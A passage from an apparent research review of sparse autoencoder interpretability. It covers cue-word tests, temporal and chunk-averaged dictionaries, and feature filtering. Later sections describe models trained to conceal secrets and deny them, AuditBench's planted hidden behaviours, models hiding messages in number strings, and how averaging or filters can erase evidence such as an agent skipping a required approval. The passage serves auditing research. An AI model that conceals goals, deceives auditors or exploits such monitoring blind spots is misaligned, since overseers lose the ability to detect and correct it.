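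These results fit the idea that a topic can be present in the whole pattern of features while the most selective single features follow form, but they are weak evidence for it. A search for features selective for mathematics written in symbols is likely to find features for the symbols themselves. One of the seven categories also compared French, Spanish and German versions of a phrase, and few people would expect those to share all their selective features.

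### Testing against known concepts

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) uses sentences simple enough that we can list every concept in them. Each has the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 possible occupations and five possible verbs. The concepts are words in roles, such as "actor as subject" and "chef as object". For each concept, Zhang and McCoy measured how often a feature fires more strongly on a sentence that contains the concept than on one that doesn't, where guessing would give 50%.

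Features from ordinary TopK SAEs averaged between 73% and 98% across six models. SAEs trained with an added loss term that ties features to the known concepts reached 97% to 100%. The activations therefore contained the concepts in a form an SAE could represent, but ordinary training missed some of them.

The score is worse at separating a word from its role. If the comparison sentences are chosen at random, a feature that fires on "actor" in *either* role would score about 99% for "actor as subject", because only about 1 in 77 of the other sentences has an actor as its object. A better test would compare "the actor will see the chef" with "the chef will see the actor", where only the roles differ.

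Artificial data with known answers can also show what a dictionary leaves out. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and most rare. Three of the four SAE designs they tried produced dictionaries that explained 71% of the variance but contained only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common.

### Inserting cue words into ordinary text

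For each model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues tested the 100 features that ranked highest by Cohen's d in a comparison of reasoning with web text. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within each group. The reasoning text came from either 1,000 hard mathematics problems with worked solutions or a collection of general questions with written-out reasoning.

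For each feature, they found the tokens on which it fired most strongly. They then inserted a few of these into 500 passages of web text, each 64 tokens long, and compared the feature's response with its response to 500 unaltered passages. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens, such as placing three at the start, scattering them through the passage, or adding pairs that often occur together. The largest effect decided the feature's class:

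| Class | Cohen's d after insertion | Share in the 14 main configurations | Share in Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 23–66% | 1–2% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16% | 7–18% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25% | 35–36% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | 10–55% | 44–57% |

If response strengths follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.8 means that a passage with the inserted tokens gets a stronger response than an unaltered one about 71% of the time. For a d of 0.2, the figure is 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

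Ma and colleagues report that between 45% and 90% of the features responded to inserted tokens across the 14 main configurations, which use two Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Including eight more configurations, with other models or ranking methods, widens the range to between 43% and 96%. Both ranges include the weakly token-driven features. In the main configurations, an average of 44% of features showed a large effect, even though only about three words were inserted into a passage of 64 tokens. Almost no features in Gemma 2 2B showed a large effect.

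The strength of the features' response matters too. In the main configuration with the fewest token-driven features, inserting tokens raised the average strength from 417 to 550, close to the 558 measured on actual reasoning. But a few very strong features can account for most of an average. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning, so the inserted words did not fully reproduce the usual response.

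Token concentration was a poor substitute for the token insertion test because it could understate how many features depended on particular words. In one configuration, the 30 most activating tokens accounted for an average of 46% of a feature's total strength, but 45% of the features responded to inserted tokens. In another, the figures were 40% and 90%.

Inserting words into unrelated text is an informative test only when the words don't bring the meaning with them. If we insert "Golden Gate Bridge" into a recipe, the recipe mentions the bridge, so a feature that represents the bridge should fire. The word "wait" can appear without any backtracking, so the test works for a backtracking feature. Even then, if the feature fires, we learn that the word is enough to activate it, but not whether it would also fire during backtracking without the word.

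### Searching for counterexamples

Some features did not respond to inserted tokens, and Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 of these per configuration with the help of Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google. The model read a feature's strongest tokens and examples and proposed an explanation of what the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- texts without reasoning that should make the feature fire, which counted if the feature reached more than half its highest strength on the original reasoning examples
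- paraphrases of the feature's strongest reasoning examples, which counted if the feature stayed below 5% of that highest strength

It wrote five of each per round and stopped once three of each had worked, or after ten rounds. It then judged from all the evidence whether the feature tracked reasoning.

None of the 248 features from the main configurations passed, nor did any of the 126 from additional configurations. One feature fired on solutions to small arithmetic problems, such as dividing 17 candies between two children. It also fired on instructions for assembling a bookshelf and setting an alarm clock when the speaker used phrases like "I need to figure out". It did not fire on a version of the candy solution without the first-person phrasing. Another feature fired on words like "separately" and "individually", whether the text was about multiplication or packing china.

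### Are the criteria too strict?

Some of the texts that Ma and colleagues count as free of reasoning seem to contain it. In the bookshelf example, the speaker works out which board goes at the bottom by looking for pre-drilled holes, which is an inference from evidence.

Some of the paraphrases also remove part of the meaning. In the original arithmetic examples, the speaker decides what to do next and then does it, but the paraphrase of the candy problem only reports the calculation. A feature for planning the next step should activate on the bookshelf text but not on the paraphrase, and this feature did so. It might therefore track something more meaningful than a phrase, though not reasoning in general.

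Another worry is that any feature would fail the test after enough attempts. Gemini could write up to 50 candidates of each kind, and if each had a 10% chance of working, it would have an 89% chance of finding at least three. But of the 153 features for which Ma and colleagues give the number of rounds, three-quarters took one or two. For those features, at least three of the first ten candidates of each kind worked, so successful candidates were not rare.

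The experiments lack a positive control, which would be a feature we already have good reason to think tracks meaning, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature. If that feature failed the same procedure, we would learn that the procedure is too strict. Without such a control, we can't say how closely a feature has to track meaning to pass.

The criteria seem reasonable for calling a single feature "the reasoning feature", since that label implies the feature fires on reasoning in any wording and on little else. They are too strict for deciding whether a feature carries any information about reasoning. Ma and colleagues accept that a feature could respond to both a cue and the reasoning that comes with it. Their tests also cover only top-ranked features, and the ranking favours cue words.

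They also steered Gemma 3 12B with three of the top features, adding each feature's direction at twice its highest observed strength while the model answered test questions. If a feature drove the model's reasoning, strengthening it might improve the answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three features. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, it fell from 37.9% without steering to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%.

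The drop to 13.6% is large, although Ma and colleagues describe the effects as minimal. It puts accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. An intervention this strong probably disrupts the model's writing in general. One could check this by adding a random vector of the same size and seeing whether accuracy falls as much.

The steering study adds little evidence against these features. Ma and colleagues point out that an improvement from steering would not have been conclusive either, because strengthening a feature for the word "wait" can make a model write "wait" more often and then check its work.

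### How often does a feature fire when it should?

Passages that fit a label but don't make the feature fire have little effect on the label's score, so the wrong label "stop" could score well. A feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages fitting its label that make it fire.

A label's accuracy in a test can be much higher than the feature's sensitivity. Suppose 1% of all passages backtrack, and a feature fires on a tenth of those and nothing else. In a test with 50 passages where it fires and 50 random ones where it doesn't, the label "backtracking" would be right more than 99% of the time, because very few of the random passages would backtrack. But the feature's sensitivity is only 10%, so an investigator who relied on it to monitor a model for backtracking would miss nine cases out of ten.

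To measure sensitivity, one can have a language model write new passages from the feature's label, without seeing its examples, and have a second reader confirm that the passages fit the label. Ma and colleagues' paraphrases show that features can miss reasoning when the wording changes, but they don't show how often this happens, because Gemini searched for failures and stopped when it had enough.

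Low sensitivity may mean that the label is too broad, as "stop" was, or that the label is right but a more specific feature has absorbed some of the cases. One can tell these apart by checking which other features fire on the missed passages. If one of them fires on nearly all the missed passages that contain a particular phrase, and ablating it has the effect expected of the general feature, absorption is the more likely explanation.

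### A protocol for one feature

Suppose a feature has the label "backtracking", and we want to know whether it deserves it.

1. Read passages from the whole range of the feature's strengths, including weak ones. Write down the best rival explanation in terms of wording, such as "fires on the word 'wait'".
2. Write 50 texts for each of the four combinations of word and meaning in the table above, before seeing how the feature responds to any of them. With 50 texts, the standard error of a firing rate is at most about 7 percentage points.
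3. Insert the feature's strongest tokens into 50 unrelated passages, in uses that don't involve backtracking.
4. Have a language model write 50 new passages from the label alone, and count how many make the feature fire.
5. Run the same steps on a feature that clearly tracks a word and on one with good evidence of tracking a meaning, so that there is something to compare the results with.
6. Ablate the feature on passages that backtrack without the word "wait", and check whether the model becomes less likely to change course.

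The label "backtracking" fits a feature that fires on most backtracking texts, with or without the word "wait", and on few other texts. A feature that fires on "wait" whether or not the text backtracks should be labeled as a feature for that word. If a feature responds to both, its label should mention both.

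## Can training make a dictionary separate meaning from wording?

Checking every feature in a dictionary of tens of thousands with that protocol would take far too long. Several groups have therefore changed how they train dictionaries, hoping to separate semantic features from surface features. One design supplies the current word separately, so that features don't have to represent it. Another rewards features for staying active from one token to the next, and several others replace single tokens with an average over a passage. Apart from the first, most of these designs assume that meaning changes more slowly than wording. This is often true, but there are important exceptions.

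### A separate vector for each token

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, gave GPT-2 Small single tokens with no surrounding text and found that 76% of the features in a public SAE for layer 8 fired on at least one token. They attribute this partly to the training text, in which some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary one. An SAE can therefore lower its error considerably by memorising the common sequences.

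Their remedy adds one term to the decoder:

x̂ = Dz + c + L(t)

Here L(t) is a learned vector for the current token t, read from a table with one entry per token in the vocabulary. The encoder stays the same. Each entry starts from the activation the model computes for the token alone, and training then adjusts it. Since the table already supplies what is typical of "wait", the SAE no longer needs a feature for that word.

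With the table, SAEs on GPT-2 Small rebuilt activations equally well with about 25% fewer active features, and fewer than 5% of their features responded to a single token. Dooms and Wilhelm also scored 20 features from each of five SAEs by hand, without knowing which SAE each feature came from. On a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), the average for a TopK SAE rose from 1.7 to 3.0 with the table, but the public SAE scored 2.5 without one. These averages are rough because each is based on only 20 features.

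Many of the features a tokenized SAE learns still track wording. Among the first 25 features in one such SAE, Dooms and Wilhelm found one that followed a theme, the plots of films. Others fired on word pairs like "shown that" and "found that", or on a number followed by "feet" or "meters". The SAE's per-token lookup table removes the need for single-word features, but not for features that track short phrases.

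The table could also store some of the meaning. Suppose 90% of the uses of "wait" in the training text mark backtracking. The SAE could represent this with a backtracking feature that fires on those tokens. Or it could store the backtracking direction in the table's entry for "wait" and use a feature that subtracts it on the other 10%. Both rebuild the activations equally well, but the second needs fewer active features, so training for sparsity favours it. No backtracking feature would then fire on the "Wait" in "Wait, that can't be right". Dooms and Wilhelm leave a closer study of the table's contents to future work.

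### Nested groups of features

The next design builds on the Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. A Matryoshka SAE requires the first part of its dictionary to rebuild the activation alone, as well as together with the rest. With two groups, the loss for one token is

‖x − Dₕzₕ − c‖² + ‖x − Dz − c‖²

where Dₕ and zₕ are the directions and strengths of the features in the first group. A limit on the number of active features enforces sparsity, as in BatchTopK.

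Nesting discourages specific features from absorbing general ones, as can happen in an ordinary SAE. Suppose "starts with S" is in the first group and "short" is in the second. If "starts with S" stopped firing on the token "short", the "short" feature could compensate in the second term of the loss but not in the first. This argument doesn't apply if both features are in the same group.

The first group of features in a Matryoshka SAE learns whatever best reconstructs the activations, which may not be meaning. When Bhalla and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs for comparison, the first group held nearly all the usable information about a token's part of speech, as well as its subject and the text it came from. The second group was much less informative about all three.

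### Rewarding agreement between neighbouring tokens

Bhalla and colleagues keep the nested loss and add a reward for consistency. In their temporal SAE, the first 20% of the features are "high-level" and the other 80% "low-level". Each training batch contains N tokens from various texts, together with the token before each one. Let sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between the high-level strengths on token i and those on the token just before token j. The added term is

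−(1/N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

The loss term is low when the high-level features on a token resemble those on the token before it and differ from those in other texts. For a batch of two tokens from different texts, the term equals 0.63 if the similarity is 1 within each text and 0 between them. If the high-level features are the same everywhere, all the similarities are 1 and the term rises to 1.39, so the SAE can't keep it low by using features that are always on. The term doesn't apply to the low-level features, which training leaves to fit whatever the high-level features miss.

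Bhalla and colleagues trained classifiers to predict an exam question's subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. The subject classifiers did better with temporal SAEs than with standard ones. Temporal SAEs also beat both Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs at identifying the source question, with little or no loss on part of speech.

The temporal SAE hardly lost any reconstruction quality either. On Gemma 2 2B, it and the Matryoshka SAE each explained 75% of the variance, compared with 76% for BatchTopK. All three had an average label score of 0.83, though such scores are a crude measure. On a standard test of absorption, the temporal SAE did slightly worse than the Matryoshka SAE (0.24 against 0.22, where lower is better), but the difference was much smaller than the spread between test cases.

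Bhalla and colleagues then varied the design on Pythia-160M. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for classifiers that could use five features:

| Change to the temporal SAE | Subject | Source question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each token with a random earlier one nearby, instead of the one just before | −2 | +11 | −10 |
| Make half the features high-level | +2 | +9 | −8 |
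| Make only 10% of the features high-level | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Only penalise differences between neighbours, without comparing texts | −7 | −10 | +1 |

The variance explained changed by at most one point in any row. The last row suggests that much of the effect comes from contrasting different texts. The first row calls for caution because training features to agree over longer distances made them much better at identifying the question but no better at identifying its subject. Anything that stays the same throughout a question, including its style and layout, can help identify it.

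The two groups are also less cleanly split than their names suggest, since both carried about as much information about parts of speech. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to the nested loss, which rewards the high-level group for reconstructing the whole activation, including grammar.

Their list of features for a steering experiment suggests the same thing. If the list puts high-level features first, as the definition does, then one high-level feature is labelled "words related to Colorado or colon", two words that share only their first letters. Seven other features would be in the low-level group, including "vaccines", "psychological concepts" and "smells and scents". These are only labels, but someone who reads only the high-level group could miss features like "vaccines".

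In the steering experiment, the temporal SAE gave a better trade-off across 30 features between introducing the intended concept and keeping the text coherent. At the highest strength shown, its feature for medical case reports still produced a readable case report, while the Matryoshka SAE's counterpart produced a long string of repeated digits. Steering usually adds a direction at every token, which suits a feature that normally stays active throughout a passage.

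### A case study on human preferences

The ranking mentioned earlier, in which "the word the" came eleventh among features stronger in rejected chatbot replies, comes from a case study by Bhalla and colleagues. The study covers the first 1,000 pairs of replies in a dataset that developers use to train chatbots to be harmless.

Some of the top 15 features fit the purpose of the dataset, such as "crime and malicious activities" in sixth place. Others don't, such as "transition words and phrases" in fourth and "legal and formal language" in seventh. The top feature is labeled "varied text concepts", which is too vague to help an investigator much.

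The odd features reflected a real pattern. Rejected replies averaged 49 tokens, compared with 38 for chosen ones. People often had to choose between a harmful reply and a useless one, and they tended to pick the useless one, which was often a single short sentence. In one pair, someone asks how a Ponzi scheme works. The preferred reply is "Sure, let's talk about it", and the rejected one tries to explain the scheme. A chatbot trained on such choices could learn to be evasive.

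Anyone could have found the difference in length by counting tokens if they had thought to, and the ranking gave Bhalla and colleagues a reason to check. The top features of the Matryoshka SAE included "specific bicycle components" and "terms related to data management", which suggested nothing useful. However, this is a single dataset, and the clue about length came largely from features for style and phrasing, which an investigator interested only in meaning might have skipped.

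### Averaging over a passage

A temporal SAE still has to reconstruct the activation at every token. Wang and colleagues instead train SAEs on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 consecutive tokens.

Averaging changes which features are worth including. In the earlier 64-token example, a feature for "wait" fires once at strength 10, and a backtracking feature fires at strength 2 on every token. After averaging, "wait" drops to 10/64, or about 0.16, while backtracking stays at 2. If the directions are perpendicular, leaving out "wait" adds only 0.02 to the squared error, and leaving out backtracking adds 4. An SAE with a limited number of active features will therefore keep backtracking. But averaging doesn't remove repeated wording, since a feature that fires at strength 10 on every tenth token still has an average strength of about 1.

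Wang and colleagues compare three versions. They take two chunks, A and B, from the same document and run each through the model separately, so that neither chunk affects the other's activations. Let μ_A and μ_B be the chunks' average activations, and let x̂(μ) be the SAE's output for input μ.

- Mean-Chunk rebuilds the chunk it reads, with the loss ‖μ_A − x̂(μ_A)‖².
- Cross-Chunk predicts the other chunk, in both directions: ½(‖μ_B − x̂(μ_A)‖² + ‖μ_A − x̂(μ_B)‖²).
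- Joint-Chunk does both. The whole dictionary rebuilds A, and the first half of it also has to predict B. In the main version, rebuilding A gets 80% of the weight and predicting B gets 20%, after adjusting for how hard each task is.

Cross-Chunk is meant to discard details found in only one passage. Two passages about a volcano may share few words, so when an SAE has to predict one from the other, a feature for volcanoes helps more than a feature for a particular phrase.

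For a fair comparison, Wang and colleagues trained these three along with a BatchTopK SAE and a temporal SAE on the same billion tokens of text. All five used one layer of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba. Each SAE had 65,536 features and a budget of 128, which lets the token-level SAEs use about 128 features on every token and the chunk-level SAEs about 128 for a whole chunk.

### A blinded census of features

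Wang and colleagues got the 17.2% figure given earlier for a standard SAE (here, BatchTopK) by testing 1,000 random features from each dictionary. For each feature, they gave a language model ten passages from different documents on which the feature fired strongly, but did not tell it which SAE the feature came from. A feature passed if one meaning or function explained at least six of the ten passages and no surface rule could fully explain the pattern.

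The pass rate was 34.8% for Mean-Chunk features, about twice the rate for BatchTopK. With samples of 1,000, the margins of error are about three percentage points for Mean-Chunk and two for BatchTopK, so chance can't explain the gap.

The temporal SAE scored 16.8%, no better than BatchTopK. Its reward may still have worked, because it applies only to the high-level group, which is a fifth of the features. If 44% of that group and 10% of the other features had passed, the total would still be 16.8%. The census measures how many features are semantic, not whether they are concentrated in one group. Mean-Chunk has more semantic features, but nothing in its dictionary marks which ones they are.

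The percentages also depend on the rubric, which counts names as a surface rule, along with fixed phrases, punctuation and markup. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet might not be counted as semantic under this rubric, even though it also fires on pictures of the bridge. The census therefore probably undercounts semantic features, perhaps more so in token-level dictionaries, where a feature can respond to a name that appears only once in a passage.

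The judge could also make the opposite error and classify a surface feature as semantic, because the judge saw only passages on which the feature fired strongly. A feature for the word "wait" should fail, but a feature for a looser set of words common in cookery writing could pass as a feature for cooking.

### Finding related passages and hidden backtracking

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the dictionaries could match passages with little shared wording. Given one chunk, the SAE had to find another from the same document among 749 candidates of the same length. At most a tenth of the distinct words across the two chunks appeared in both. Cross-Chunk ranked the right chunk in the top five in 77.0% of searches, compared with 64.1% for the temporal SAE, the better of the two token-level SAEs. Random guessing would do so in 0.7% of searches.

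This test closely resembles Cross-Chunk's training task, since both involve linking two passages from the same document, and that may explain part of Cross-Chunk's lead. Passages from the same document can also share a language, style or layout, so a method could link them correctly without relying on their subject.

The backtracking test is closer to what an investigator needs. A language model wrote 500 passages for each of five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking. Wang and colleagues used 400 of each to choose one feature per kind from every dictionary. They set each feature's threshold so that at most 5% of ordinary documents would exceed it. The remaining 100 passages of each kind were also rewritten in two ways, one keeping the reasoning without the usual cue words and the other keeping cue words without the reasoning.

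In this test, Mean-Chunk detected 66% of the backtracking passages without cue words, while the token-level SAEs detected under 5%. On the original passages, though, the temporal SAE did best across the five kinds of reasoning. A token-level feature can work very well when the cue words are present.

The rewrites with cue words were harder for some SAEs than for others. Each rewrite had to include the words on which the BatchTopK and temporal SAEs' features had fired, but no words were chosen this way for the chunk-level features. This helps to explain the SAEs' combined scores. The combined score is the average, over all five kinds of reasoning, of the share of cue-free passages a feature detects and the share of cue-only passages it correctly ignores. BatchTopK scored 46.6% and the temporal SAE 25.9%, while three versions of Joint-Chunk scored between 59% and 64%. A detector that never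 fired would score 50%, because it would miss every cue-free passage and ignore every cue-only passage. The Joint-Chunk versions beat that baseline but are far from reliable.

Some of BatchTopK's false alarms came from scoring each document by its strongest token. When Wang and colleagues instead averaged feature strengths over 128-token chunks and reset the thresholds, the share of cue-only passages that the backtracking feature correctly left unflagged rose by 24 percentage points, but the share of original passages it detected fell by 31 points.

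### Conversation turns

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) applies the Mean-Chunk idea to chatbot conversations, using a turn (one message from the user or the chatbot) as the unit. This makes long conversations easier to study because there are fewer feature activations to examine. With 128 active features at each of four layers, a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens gives about 5,000 activations instead of 128,000.

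One of their examples is the chatbot reply "The highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9 is 95." The turn-averaged SAE had a feature labeled as incorrect answers to such puzzles, whereas an ordinary SAE had only features for digits and arithmetic. Der and colleagues chose this example because the contrast was clear. The label is also open to doubt, because a feature that fires on all such puzzles would get the same label if the chatbots in the data nearly always got them wrong.

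In two larger comparisons, a language model read the labels of the active features. In the first, it had to pick which of ten turns the features came from. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with an ordinary SAE, using each feature's highest strength in the turn, but 73.9% with the turn-averaged SAE. In the second, it judged which of two lists of labels better covered a summary of the turn's content, form, tone and purpose. The turn-averaged SAE's list won 79.7% of direct comparisons with the list from the same ordinary SAE.

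Averaging seems to lose detail but gain breadth, though the labels may explain part of the second result. Der and colleagues had a model label turn-averaged features from whole turns, and ordinary features from passages with the most active tokens marked. Labels based on whole turns naturally read more like descriptions of a turn. The gap was much smaller, 0.663 to 0.617, on a numerical measure of how similar the labels were to the summary.

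An SAE trained on averages is useless for individual tokens. When Der and colleagues tried it, the squared error was 1.8 times the squared size of the activations, so always guessing zero would have been better. They also trained a nested SAE in which the first half of the features rebuilds the turn's average and the whole dictionary rebuilds each token:

Σₜ‖xₜ − x̂(xₜ)‖² + ‖x̄ − x̂ₕ(x̄)‖²

Here x̄ is the average over the turn and x̂ₕ uses only the first half. The dictionary reconstructed tokens about as well as an ordinary SAE, and averages nearly as well as the turn-averaged SAE. But its labels covered the summaries less well than either SAE's labels did, so reconstructing both targets well was not enough to make the dictionary informative about both.

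### Reasoning steps

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, rebuild the text of a reasoning step instead of an activation. An encoder reads the step and everything before it, and turns them into one sparse list of strengths. A decoder gets the earlier text and this list, and has to write the step. The loss is

−(1/L) Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | earlier text, strengths, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) + λ·(sum of the strengths)

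where t₁ to t_L are the tokens of the step. The decoder already has the earlier text, so the list only needs to contain what the step adds. To check this, Yang and colleagues gave the decoder a list from one problem and the earlier text from another. Language models judged that the resulting steps repeated almost nothing from the first problem.

What a step adds includes its wording. Yang and colleagues trained classifiers on the strengths to predict properties of a step. On grade-school mathematics problems, with an encoder based on a small Qwen model, the results were:

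| Property of the step | Simple guess | Ordinary SAE, all tokens of the step | Step-level SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it is correct (accuracy) | 70.5% | 74.4% | 78.6% |
| Length (error in tokens) | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.1 |
| First token (perplexity, lower is better) | 61.0 | 61.6 | 4.1 |

The largest improvements are for length and the first token, which are surface properties. This makes sense, because the decoder has to write the step word for word. On harder problems, the ordinary SAE predicted correctness better than this step-level SAE (86.9% against 82.7%).

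Yang and colleagues conclude that language models partly represent whether a step is correct while writing it. Their evidence is indirect, because the encoder and decoder start as copies of a small language model but then learn a new task, so the feature strengths may not match anything the original model computes.

### Does meaning change slowly?

Temporal and chunk-level SAEs separate what lasts from what passes quickly. An investigator wants to separate meaning from form, which is a different distinction:

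| | Lasts for a passage | Lasts for a few tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The text is about medicine | The speaker drops a plan in one clause |
| Form | The text is in French, or is a numbered list | A comma, or the word "the" |

These methods work well if most features fall in the top left or bottom right. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this. In their tests, the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation. They therefore trained a dictionary that splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a remainder, and only the remainder has to be sparse.

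Some of their results support the assumption. In 50 short stories, the predictable part stayed similar within an event and changed when the next event began. Ordinary SAEs mostly resembled the fast-changing part of the activations. Other results go against the assumption. The predictable part also reflected who was speaking in a chat and was useful for parsing sentences like "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb. The new part contained features with labels like "optimism" and "manipulation". So slow features can concern grammar or format, and a feature that an investigator badly wants to find may be fast.

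Averaging can nearly erase a brief event. Suppose an AI agent writes 512 tokens about booking a flight and mentions in passing that it will skip a required approval. If a feature for skipping approval fires at strength 10 on only two tokens, its average strength is about 0.04. Over a 32-token chunk containing both tokens, the average would be about 0.6. Shorter chunks therefore preserve brief events better, but they also retain more information about wording.

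A temporal SAE can still represent the event, though probably not in the high-level group. Suppose four high-level features are each active at strength 2 on two neighbouring tokens, and a fifth is active at strength 4 on only one of them. The cosine similarity between the two tokens falls from 1 to 0.71, which training penalises. The brief feature would add less to the training loss in the low-level group, alongside the features for commas and word endings.

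A meaning can also span a whole sentence but appear strongly in the activations at only one token. Der and colleagues cite earlier work in which the activation at a full stop summarised the sentence before it. They also observe that conceptual features in ordinary SAEs often fire at scattered positions rather than on neighbouring tokens.

The backtracking test does not resolve this problem. Wang and colleagues' instructions required the reasoning in each passage to span at least two 128-token chunks, so Mean-Chunk's 66% applies only to backtracking spread over a long passage. Their own example of backtracking without a cue word, about the blocked route, is a single sentence.

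Form that persists through a text causes the opposite error. A French passage nearly always has a French neighbour, so a feature for French helps Cross-Chunk as much as a feature for the subject does. The same applies to legal language, computer code and numbered lists. Wang and colleagues found that a network without a sparsity limit could predict 68% of the variance in a neighbouring chunk's average, but this figure doesn't separate shared subject from shared style. Turn-averaged SAEs also have such features, including one for outlines with Roman numerals. These features are useful for describing a document, but a persistent feature needs testing before anyone treats it as semantic.

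A more direct approach would be to train on pairs with the same meaning and different wording, such as a passage and its translation. A feature for French would not help an SAE predict one from the other, and the SAE could still represent brief events if the pairs were short enough. None of these designs uses such pairs. The closest is the SAE that Zhang and McCoy trained with an added loss for known concepts. It recovered nearly all of those concepts, but only because the researchers could list every one in advance. Training on translated pairs would not require such a list, though the resulting features could only be as good as the translations.

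## How are semantic features picked out of a finished dictionary, and what can the filter hide?

Most people who use SAEs download a published dictionary instead of training their own. They run a model on some text and get a list of active features for every token. Even a short question to a chatbot can produce thousands of entries, many of them about commas, word endings or the start of a reply. People therefore filter the list, usually by how often each feature fires on ordinary text or by its label.

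Filtering is cheap and works with any dictionary. But a filter for surface features also removes evidence that happens to take a surface form. If a model has learned to hide messages in strings of numbers, a feature for strings of numbers is exactly what an auditor needs to see. (An auditor here is the person or AI agent trying to find out what behaviour a model has learned.)

### Giving more weight to rare features

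Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another answered as though it knew the user's gender, and a third followed an instruction hidden in an encoded string. For each model, they gave a list of active SAE features to an auditor, a smaller language model that had to guess the secret.

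To decide which features went on the list, they ranked them by

score = (average strength on the selected tokens) × log(1/density)

The formula follows TF-IDF, a document-search method that gives a word more weight if it is common in one document but rare in the rest of the collection.

Suppose a feature connected with sentence endings has an average strength of 12 and a density of 0.4, meaning it fires on 40% of tokens. With natural logarithms, its score is 12 × 0.92, or 11.0. A feature for an unusual topic, with a strength of 3 and a density of 0.0005, scores 3 × 7.60, or 22.8. The topic feature ranks higher even though it fires only a quarter as strongly.

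| Density | Weight, log(1/density) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 |

The weight varies much more among frequent features than among rare ones. It grows more than sixfold as density falls from 0.5 to 0.01, but only doubles from 0.01 to 0.0001. The formula is therefore good at ranking features that fire nearly everywhere low, and it orders the rest mostly by strength.

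Rarity doesn't reliably show whether a feature tracks meaning. A feature for the word "wait" could easily be as rare as one for an unusual topic. With a density of 0.0005 and an average strength of 10, the "wait" feature would score 76 and rank above both features in the example. Density weighting removes features for commas and "the", but features for uncommon words and fixed phrases keep their rank or rise.

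The average in the formula covers only tokens the researchers select, and this choice can matter as much as the weight. To find features related to the user's gender, Cywiński and colleagues selected first-person pronouns in the user's message, guessing that the model would store facts about the user there. To find features related to the secret word, they used the markers that open the assistant's turn. Averaging over only a few tokens also avoids diluting a feature that fires on just one of them.

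Cywiński and colleagues took the densities for the SAEs on Gemma 2 9B from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features. For an SAE on Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model, they counted firings on 2 million tokens of web text. That sample is large enough for this purpose because the logarithm dampens errors. A feature that fires once in the sample gets a weight of 14.5, and one that fires four times gets 13.1. A feature that never fires has no finite weight, so anyone using the formula has to set a minimum density.

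Web text is a questionable reference for chatbots, though. A feature that fires whenever an assistant starts to reply may be very rare on web pages, and would then get a high weight despite firing in every conversation the auditor reads. Using densities from ordinary chatbot conversations instead should correct for this.

### A cut-off at 1%

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, used the same score more strictly when they compared SAEs with their own method. They first set aside every feature with a density of 0.01 or more, then took the k highest-scoring features from the rest. They turned to the common features only if fewer than k rare ones were active. They preferred rare features because common ones tended to have vague labels and were hard to interpret.

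A hard limit on density can rank a weak feature above a much stronger one that is almost equally rare. A feature with a density of 0.009 and a strength of 0.5 scores 2.4, yet it goes on the list before one with a density of 0.011 and a strength of 20, which scores 90. The limit also fails to filter out the feature for "wait", which passes easily.

No ranking helps much if the dictionary has few features of the kind the auditor wants. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tried an SAE as one way to recover what Chinese open models know about subjects they have learned not to discuss, such as the Tiananmen protests. They excluded keywords about Chinese topics when generating the labels, so that the SAE could not simply work as a text search. A few features seemed to add information, but most responded only to particular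 tokens.

### Filtering by label

The other common approach is to have a language model read the labels and decide which features to keep. Cywiński and colleagues did this for the gender secret. They gave the auditor the labels of the 200 highest-scoring features in batches of 50 and told it to keep only features with a strong and explicit connection to gender. The auditor then guessed the gender from the remaining features. The filter's main purpose was to shorten the list, because the auditor, a model with 4 billion parameters, performed poorly with more than about 50 labels at once.

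When Balasubramanian and Feizi repeated the gender test with their own version of the SAE method, guesses were no better than chance without the filter. But the auditor could use this filter only because they already knew that the secret was the user's gender and had to find out which one. In most audits, nobody knows the subject of the secret in advance.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, needed a filter for that harder situation. AuditBench is a collection of 56 test models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, which are behaviours that researchers train into a model so that auditors can try to find them. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked. The auditor is an AI agent that can chat with a model and use extra tools, one of which returns SAE features. The tool works as follows:

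1. It runs the test model on 50 fixed questions, such as "What are you not allowed to say?", and records the activations at layer 50.
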